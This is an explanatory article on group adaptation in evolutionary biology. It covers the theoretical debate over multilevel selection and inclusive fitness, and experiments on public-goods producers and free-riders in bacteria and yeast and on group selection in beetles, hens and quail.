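Sober and Wilson object that group adaptation doesn't require selection within groups to be absent. Contributing can become almost universal while free-riders still have an advantage in every mixed group, as in the two-level model with λ = 100. Sober and Wilson would call a trait a group adaptation if group selection dominated its evolution. Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, takes this to mean that group selection must account for more than half of the selection on the trait.

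But even strong group selection can leave groups far from their optimum. In one version of the model, groups do best when two-thirds of their members contribute, but end up with only about one-third contributing. Sober and Wilson accept that such compromises occur and leave open what to call them.

Gardner and Grafen concede that no real group is entirely free of internal selection. They note that the theory of individual adaptation has the same problem, because it assumes perfectly fair meiosis. In practice, they would accept group adaptation where selection within groups has a negligible effect, which they think is true of only a few species. Clarke explains that Gardner later defended the requirement by arguing that a group's parts can evolve a common purpose only if there is no significant conflict between them.

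The requirement concerns what selection has designed a trait to do, not whether groups reach their highest payoff. Half-siblings in the running case evolve to contribute fully and earn the maximum of 2, even though selection within groups opposes contributors until then. But in the three-player game, groups can remain at a payoff of 0 even with complete repression.

Sober and Wilson also object that Gardner and Grafen treat individuals and groups differently. Gardner and Grafen hold that individuals always evolve as if to maximise their **inclusive fitness**, which counts an individual's effects on its own reproduction and, weighted by relatedness, its effects on the reproduction of others. On this view, contributing in a clonal group is an individual adaptation, even though there is no selection among the group's members. Sober and Wilson think this breaks Williams's rule that adaptation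 at a level requires selection at that level.

Clarke argues that the contradiction disappears if "individual selection" can also mean selection among all individuals in the population, whichever group they belong to. Clonal contributors do better than free-riders across the population, even though members of the same group do equally well. But Clarke notes that Gardner and Grafen never say they use the term this way.

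### Can groups pass the test for the wrong reason?

Okasha and Paternotte accept Gardner and Grafen's method but raise a different objection. A group of clonal aphids that never interact could multiply quickly because each aphid has good genes. Gardner and Grafen's links can hold in this case, even though selection has shaped the individuals and not the group.

To identify such cases, Okasha and Paternotte use **contextual analysis**, a regression that separates the effect of an individual's own trait from the effect of its group's average trait. In the running example, a player's payoff is 3X − p, where X is the share of contributors in its group and p is 1 for a contributor and 0 for a free-rider. The coefficient of X would be zero for aphids that do not interact.

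The regression can't separate the two effects in clonal groups, because every member has the same trait as its group. Okasha and Paternotte therefore ask what would happen if a mutation made one member different. If its success still matched that of the others, something such as policing must be keeping their success equal. This test is also strict. A group of clonal contributors fails it even though contributing spread only because it benefited other group members, since a mutant free-rider's payoff would be 1 higher than everyone else's.

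They also show that the choice between clonality and repression depends on which genes the links cover. Suppose groups of four contain two strains, A and B. Groups with two of each do best, while all-A and all-B groups are equally common and do equally badly. If members of each group share its success equally, neither strain becomes more common, even though some groups do better than others. The fifth link therefore fails for repressed groups if it covers only genes already in the population. If the links cover any gene that could exist, they hold exactly when all members of each group have equal success, provided that the necessary mutations can occur together. In that case, clonality alone is not enough, because some members of a clonal group may receive more help than others.

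### Colonies with queens and workers

Gardner and Grafen's model counts group members as interchangeable, which does not fit the insect colonies that inspired the term "superorganism". *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) extended this model to colonies in which one queen does all the reproducing and the workers are sterile. No other colony member competes with the queen to reproduce, so only differences between colonies can change gene frequencies. All six links hold, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine how the colony behaves.

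Selection can act on genes that make workers better at their jobs only if the queen is related to the workers, because otherwise those genes could help the colony without reaching the next generation. Any relatedness above zero is enough. Twyman and Gardner think this helps explain why queens in many species could later evolve to mate with several males. Mating with several males makes the colony's members less alike but can give the queen a larger workforce.

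All six links fail if workers lay eggs or a colony has several queens. Twyman and Gardner acknowledge that one queen rarely controls all reproduction, and is known to do so only in some stingless bees and ants. Their model also leaves out conflicts over how many males and females the colony should raise, in which even sterile workers' interests can differ from the queen's.

They also suggest that groups with repressed competition could satisfy all six links if a new variant were introduced as a whole group, for example by migration. In the three-player game, a group of three contributors arriving from elsewhere would earn 3 each while everyone else earned 0. But their offspring would lose this advantage if they joined groups at random.

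### Is policing itself a group adaptation?

Gardner and Grafen say worker policing can't be a group adaptation, because a group has to repress internal competition before it can evolve adaptations of its own. They explain policing by the workers' own genetic interests. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker's sons is 0.375 if the queen has mated once, but only 0.15 if ten males have fathered equal shares of the workers. In the second case, a worker benefits from replacing another worker's son with one of the queen's.

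Relatedness may not fully explain policing. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports that policing also makes colonies more efficient. Sober and Wilson argue that punishment can spread through group selection if it benefits the group but disadvantages the punisher, which would make it a group adaptation. In the model in *The evolution of competition and policing*, selection between groups favours policing. Clarke finds both positions consistent because they define group adaptation differently.

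### Kin selection or group selection?

Biologists can often describe the same evolutionary change in terms of relatives or groups. The table gives both descriptions for the running example. Multiplying each figure by x(1 − x), where x is the contributors' share of the population, gives its effect on the rate at which x changes.

| Relatedness (R) | Effect on the contributor | Effect through relatives | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
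|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | +2.4 | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |

The second and third columns give the kin-selection account, and the next two give the group-selection account. The two accounts always add up to the same total, and *Price's equation made clear* concludes that the long debate between them was "largely over nothing".

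But the two accounts are useful for different questions. In the row for R = 0.25, the kin account shows directly that contributors would lose 0.4 without benefits from relatives. The group account shows that repressing competition would remove the loss of 0.6 and raise the total to 0.8.

The choice also affects what biologists think traits are for. Inclusive fitness gives every trait the same ultimate purpose, whereas Sober and Wilson want to keep conflicts between individual and group interests visible. Clarke argues that no fact can settle which concept of adaptation to use, but that whether members of a group compete is a matter of fact.

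*Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies of group and multilevel selection, of which 68 discussed whether the accounts are equivalent. Only 12 of the 68 said without qualification that they are, and three said they are not. Another 14 accepted that the mathematics is equivalent but not the explanations, and the other 39 said it depends on the case.

Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, argues that group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent in general. Hamilton's rule correctly predicts the direction of selection in linear games, but it can fail when the effect of a contribution depends on how many others contribute. In the three-player game, a lone contributor among free-riders loses 1 and helps nobody, so the rule seems to rule out contributing at any relatedness below 1. But if R is 0.6, both partners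 of a rare contributor also contribute 36% of the time. The rare contributor then earns 4 × 0.36 − 1 = 0.44 on average, so contributors spread.

Averaging costs and benefits over the groups that actually form can make the rule hold, but these averages change with relatedness and the mix of strategies. Van Veelen considers this reverse-engineering. He also argues that not all group selection is kin selection, because people with similar norms may seek each other out without having inherited those norms from a common source.

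Both sides use the Price equation, but *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory* objects that it only records what happened to individuals over one generation and does not describe processes at several levels. For example, the equation alone can't explain why groups in the two-level model never settle at their best composition.

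## What has been seen in populations of microbes and animals?

Biologists can measure payoffs in microbes, whereas theorists choose the payoffs in their models. Yeast can go through about 100 generations in ten days. The change in each strain's share of the population shows which strain selection favours, and the number of cells in a culture shows how well the group has done. The cell count already reflects what contributors give up, because a cell that uses energy to make a public good has less left for dividing.

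### Bacteria that lose in every group but gain overall

In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) engineered two strains of *Escherichia coli* to play a public goods game. The public good is a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for antibiotic resistance. Both strains carry the gene, but only one, the producer, makes the molecule. They engineered the strains because natural bacteria may already have evolved ways to limit free-riders.

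The researchers prepared 12 cultures, ranging from no producers to all producers, and let them grow without the antibiotic. They then diluted each culture a hundredfold into medium containing the antibiotic and waited 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster than producers within the mixtures, but cultures that started with more producers grew larger. Over 21 trials, the correlation between the starting share of producers and the final size was 0.988. As in the earlier example of two groups of 100, the producers' share fell within the mixtures but rose overall, by an average of 10.5 percentage points when the ten mixed cultures were pooled.

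In this first experiment, the researchers set the differences between groups by hand. They then showed that chance can also create such differences, by diluting an even mixture of the two strains so heavily that each of 288 small wells received only a few cells. If wells receive 2.4 cells on average, about 21% of them should start with only producers and another 21% with only non-producers. If they receive 19.2 on average, almost every well should contain both strains. Producers' overall share rose after one round of growth only if the average number of founding cells per well was small enough.

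The researchers also repeated the process, starting with 10% producers and an average of two or three founders per well. At the end of each round they pooled all the wells, diluted the mixture and distributed it again. After five rounds, producers made up more than 95% of the population. In the first round, only about seven of the 288 wells would have started with producers alone, but the populations in such wells grow the most, so they supply a large share of the next round's founders.

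Each well in this experiment contributed to the pool according to how much it had grown, without the researchers selecting the best wells. But the researchers did choose how few cells founded each group and when to mix the groups again, and both choices affected the outcome. Chuang and colleagues point out that if the cultures had kept growing until they stopped on their own, those with 20% and 80% producers would have reached similar sizes. Groups with more producers would then have had no advantage, and producers would have declined overall as well as within each group.

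### When a collapse rescues the public good

A population can also create small groups by shrinking. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, modified the same system so that the signal helps cells survive the antibiotic gentamicin. In their computer model, free-riders spread until there is too little of the public good and the population collapses. The few survivors are then scattered over many groups, some of which contain only contributors. Those groups grow and restore the population, until free-riders spread again.

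To test this, the researchers distributed bacteria over a plate of wells, let them grow for 15.5 hours, then moved a tenth of each culture into gentamicin for 8.5 hours. In the first round, each well received thousands of cells, 20% of them producers, so all the wells were much alike. At a high dose of gentamicin, the population collapsed.

For the second round, the researchers prepared populations with the density and composition left by the collapse. On one plate of 96 wells, 42 were empty, 45 contained only non-producers, five contained both strains and four contained only producers. A typical producer-only well ended the round with 1,360 living cells. The researchers counted the other wells as contributing nothing, which gives a total of 5,440 cells, or about 283 per millilitre. On that assumption, nearly all the survivors would be producers, although only nine of the 96 wells had started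 with any.

The researchers estimated much of this recovery from the measured growth of 45 wells of each pure type and the number of such wells on a plate, although they also followed some plates to the end and saw them recover. They ran two rounds, so they observed one collapse and the start of one recovery rather than the repeated cycle in the model. Mutants that resist gentamicin without the signal can also rescue a population of free-riders. This happened less often at the high dose, where the population was also smallest.

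Even after recovering, the population was at most about 3% as dense as it had been at the start of the first round. A collapse can save contributors from extinction, but a population that depends on repeated collapses is sometimes close to extinction, which lowers its long-run average density.

### Why yeast producers and non-producers coexist

Yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose to sucrose, and most strains secrete the enzyme invertase to split sucrose into glucose and fructose. The reaction takes place near the cell wall, but the producer captures only about 1% of the sugar it releases, and the rest diffuses away to other cells. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* describes how Jeff Gore and colleagues tested in 2009 whether non-producers would therefore take over. In most of their competitions, producers and non-producers settled at a stable mixture.

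Keeping just 1% of the sugar they release can be enough for producers to outgrow non-producers when producers are rare. Suppose each producer releases 100 units of sugar, keeps one and shares the other 99 equally with the whole population. If one cell in 1,000 is a producer, non-producers get about 0.1 units each and producers get 1.1, or 11 times as much. If half the cells are producers, non-producers get 49.5 units and producers 50.5, a difference of 2%. Extra sugar speeds up growth a lot when cells are starving and very little when they have plenty. The unit a producer keeps therefore speeds up its growth by more than making invertase slows it when producers are rare, but by less when they are common. The discounting game has the same kind of balance.

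Population size also matters because a dense population releases more sugar into the shared pool. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, tracked both the number of yeast cells and the share of producers. Depending on the starting mixture, a population either approached a stable coexistence or collapsed. According to Technology Networks' *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment*, the surviving mixed populations spiralled towards their equilibrium and, although they looked healthy in stable conditions, were less able than pure producers to withstand a sudden shock.

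### A mixture that produces more cells than producers alone

In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found that a yeast population can do best when only some of its cells make invertase, whereas the simplest models of this system predict that it would do best if every cell did. They first checked that making invertase has both a drawback and a benefit. When yeast had glucose but no sucrose, so that invertase was useless, non-producers had a 4% fitness advantage. When each strain grew alone on sucrose, producers divided about 20% faster.

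The researchers then put mixtures of the two strains on plates of agar, a firm jelly, containing 2% sucrose. They varied the starting share of producers from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points and counted the cells once the sugar had run out. The count was highest in mixed cultures. To find out why, the researchers built a model from known details of yeast biochemistry and removed one feature at a time. Three features turned out to be necessary:

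- **Yeast wastes glucose when it has plenty.** If nearly all cells make invertase, they split the sucrose quickly and glucose levels shoot up. The cells then take up glucose fast but turn less of it into new cells. With some non-producers present, the glucose peak is lower and lasts longer, so the same amount of sugar yields more cells. With too few producers, most cells have to take in sucrose directly, which is also inefficient.
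- **Producers don't stop when the job is done.** They adjust their output to the level of glucose rather than sucrose, so they keep making invertase after the sucrose has gone.
- **The strains are not perfectly mixed.** Producers and their neighbours are exposed to more of the glucose peak than other cells.

Experiments supported two of these explanations. Mixtures no longer did better than pure producers at a sucrose concentration of 0.01%, where yeast wastes little or no glucose, or in vigorously shaken flasks, where the strains mix thoroughly. The researchers could test the remaining explanation only in the model, because they had no easy way to make yeast adjust its invertase output to sucrose.

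In a two-player game, a mixture does best if a producer and a non-producer together earn more than two producers, as in the earlier two-level model with a mixed optimum.

Commenting on the result in Arnold's *Cheating yeast help group*, an article in *The Scientist*, the biologist Michael Travisano suggested that yeast populations tolerate non-producers "because a mixed strategy is to everyone's benefit". Gore replied, in effect, that the best mixture may not last. If the two strains grow at different rates, their shares will change, and it is still an open question what the population will evolve to.

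MacLean and colleagues found that producers did better than non-producers when rare and worse when common. They estimated that the two strains would grow equally fast at about 38% producers on well-mixed plates and 46% on poorly mixed ones. Their model predicts that a population at this balance produces more cells than one made up entirely of producers, but fewer than the best mixture would. Selection therefore doesn't bring the population to the best mixture. The estimated balance comes from single bouts of growth, so it assumes that the strains would behave the same way over many rounds.

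### Invertase production that rose despite free-riders

Contributors can also evolve to contribute more or less. Earlier experiments suggested that microbes evolve to produce less of a public good when free-riders can outcompete them, as they do when the strains are well mixed. Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve*, tested this with a stronger free-rider. Earlier free-riders could hardly grow on sucrose by themselves, which helped the two strains to coexist. The new free-riders could slowly digest sucrose inside the cell, and they outcompeted producers over 24 hours whether producers started as 1% or 90% of the culture.

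The researchers mixed about 10% producers with these non-producers in three shaken cultures and moved a small sample of each to fresh medium every day. Over ten days, or roughly 100 generations, the producers' share fell from about 10% to 6% and then levelled off, when it should have kept declining.

The researchers tested one producer from each of the three cultures and three more from cultures that had evolved without non-producers. All six secreted more invertase than their ancestor and competed better than it did against the original non-producers. Most of this advantage disappeared when glucose replaced sucrose, which suggests that sucrose digestion was the main reason for it. An ancestral strain with an added invertase gene could also withstand competition from non-producers for ten days.

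Making more invertase helped producers in two ways. First, it raised sugar levels around the cells, which led producers to make more of the proteins that carry sugar into the cell. Second, the rise in sugar reduced the efficiency of non-producers more than that of producers. Producers capture some sugar before it spreads, so non-producers are exposed to slightly lower sugar levels, where efficiency falls more steeply as sugar rises.

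The second effect resembles spite, because producers gain partly by making their rivals waste sugar. The strain with the added gene grew faster on sucrose than its ancestor, but faster growth at high sugar levels can mean fewer cells from the same amount of food. Higher contributions therefore do not by themselves show that the population came closer to its optimum. About 94% of the cells in the mixed cultures were also still non-producers at the end.

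### Do these conflicts occur in nature?

About a tenth of known yeast strains make no invertase, which researchers had taken as a sign that free-riders exist outside the laboratory. In *The Upside of Slackers*, a commentary on the mixed-culture experiment, Meadows (2010) wondered whether free-riders also help wild populations.

In *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, Bozdag and Greig (2014) looked for non-producers among 110 wild strains. If non-producers are free-riders, they should live alongside producers in the same habitat, but if strains have adapted to the amount of sucrose around them, those from the same habitat should be alike. Eighty of the strains were *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, a relative of baker's yeast that people don't use for fermentation, and came from oak and maple trees. The other 30 were baker's yeast from apparently natural places,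 including remote forests in China.

All 110 strains produced invertase. If 5% of wild strains were non-producers, the chance of finding none among 110 independent strains would be about 0.4%. Strains from the same place may be closely related, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Only three strains, all from sugary palm nectar, had extra invertase genes, and they made more of the enzyme. In an earlier survey of 91 strains, seven of the 11 non-producers came from olive processing or human faeces, which contain little sucrose. Two others came from wine, where many producers also live, so the older evidence is mixed. Bozdag and Greig conclude that adaptation to local food explains the variation better than social conflict does.

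The survey doesn't contradict the laboratory experiments, which show what happens when researchers put both strains together. But it provides no evidence that the laboratory mixture, in which more than half the cells are non-producers, is common in the wild. The laboratory producer is also unusual because it made far less invertase than wild strains did.

Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, object to the label "cooperation". The replicator equation assumes that strains would grow equally fast if they had no effect on each other. On sucrose, however, a rare producer grows faster than a rare non-producer because it keeps some of the sugar it produces. They argue that coexistence surprised researchers only because terms such as "cooperation" and "public good" had led them to expect free-riders to win.

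The paper illustrates this with a model in which each strain has its own basic growth rate, and the density of each strain speeds up or slows down growth. In its example, the strains' effects on each other form a prisoner's dilemma. The equations give the following long-run densities.

| Basic growth rates | Producers | Non-producers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strains 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
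| Producers 2, non-producers 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Producers 2, no non-producers present | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

Faster basic growth lets the producers survive, but the mixed population is only about 70% as dense as producers alone would be. Changing the label therefore doesn't close the gap between the evolved population and the best one. The objection is strongest against the linear game, since games with diminishing returns already allow producers and non-producers to coexist.

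### Breeding from the best groups

Animal breeders have also tested whether traits of whole groups can respond to selection. In the 1970s Michael Wade kept flour beetles in groups and bred from those with the largest or the smallest populations. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. Selection within groups probably opposed the evolution of large groups to some extent, since a beetle that eats others gains food but shrinks its group.

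Wade formed his groups at random, so the response didn't depend on putting relatives together. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* notes that selecting individual beetles, by contrast, did not change population size. In a similar experiment on plants, Charles Goodnight could change leaf area by selecting groups but not by selecting individuals. This can happen if genes that help an individual grow also make it a worse neighbour.

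In a study published in 1996, William Muir applied the method to laying hens. He housed each family, made up of hens with the same father, in a cage of nine birds, and kept or rejected whole families according to their survival and egg production. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, which was similar to the mortality of unselected hens that lived alone. Unlike Wade's beetles, the hens in a cage were related, so a gene that made a hen less harmful to her cage-mates often benefited copies of itself in them.

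*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment with two lines of Japanese quail, both selected for weight at six weeks while food was restricted. In one line, breeders took account of each bird's genetic effects on its cage-mates' weight as well as on its own. Weight in this line rose by about 0.5 grams per round of selection over 23 rounds. In the other line, breeders considered only the effects on a bird's own weight. These birds got no heavier, and deaths increased by about 0.3 per round. Apparently, the birds' own ability to grow improved, but they also harmed each other more, which cancelled out the gain.

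Such experiments need a comparison line bred without selection. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency*, a study of cereal crops, lacked one. It compared the selected plants with commercial varieties grown nearby and with their own first field generation. According to the paper, other genetic effects, such as the extra vigour of hybrids, could therefore explain the results.

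In all these experiments, people chose the groups. The results show that group traits can be heritable enough to respond to selection, but not how often nature selects groups this strongly. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, most biologists think the best conditions for group selection, which include failed groups leaving no survivors, are rare. A breeder can also select for any trait, including one that harms the group. Wade's populations, for example, responded to selection for small size just as they did to selection for large size.

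### How close did these populations come to their optimum?

To measure the gap, researchers need to know which mixture gives the highest group output and which one selection leads to. MacLean and colleagues studied both in the same system and found that they differ.

In the bacteria studied by Chuang and colleagues, output rose with the share of producers, so a group did best when every member contributed. Selection lowered the share of producers within each well, but repeatedly forming new groups from a few founders brought the population close to full contribution. The same two strains can therefore end up with almost all producers or almost none, depending on how groups form and how long they last.

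For the hens, the benchmark is the mortality of birds that live alone. Cage-mates can't harm these birds, so their death rate is roughly the lowest possible without social conflict, and Muir's line nearly reached it. His method also removed much of the selection within groups. Because he kept or rejected whole families, a hen that did well at her cage-mates' expense gained little reproductive advantage and could cause her family to be rejected. In the yeast cultures, by contrast, a cell that grew faster than its neighbours always left more descendants.
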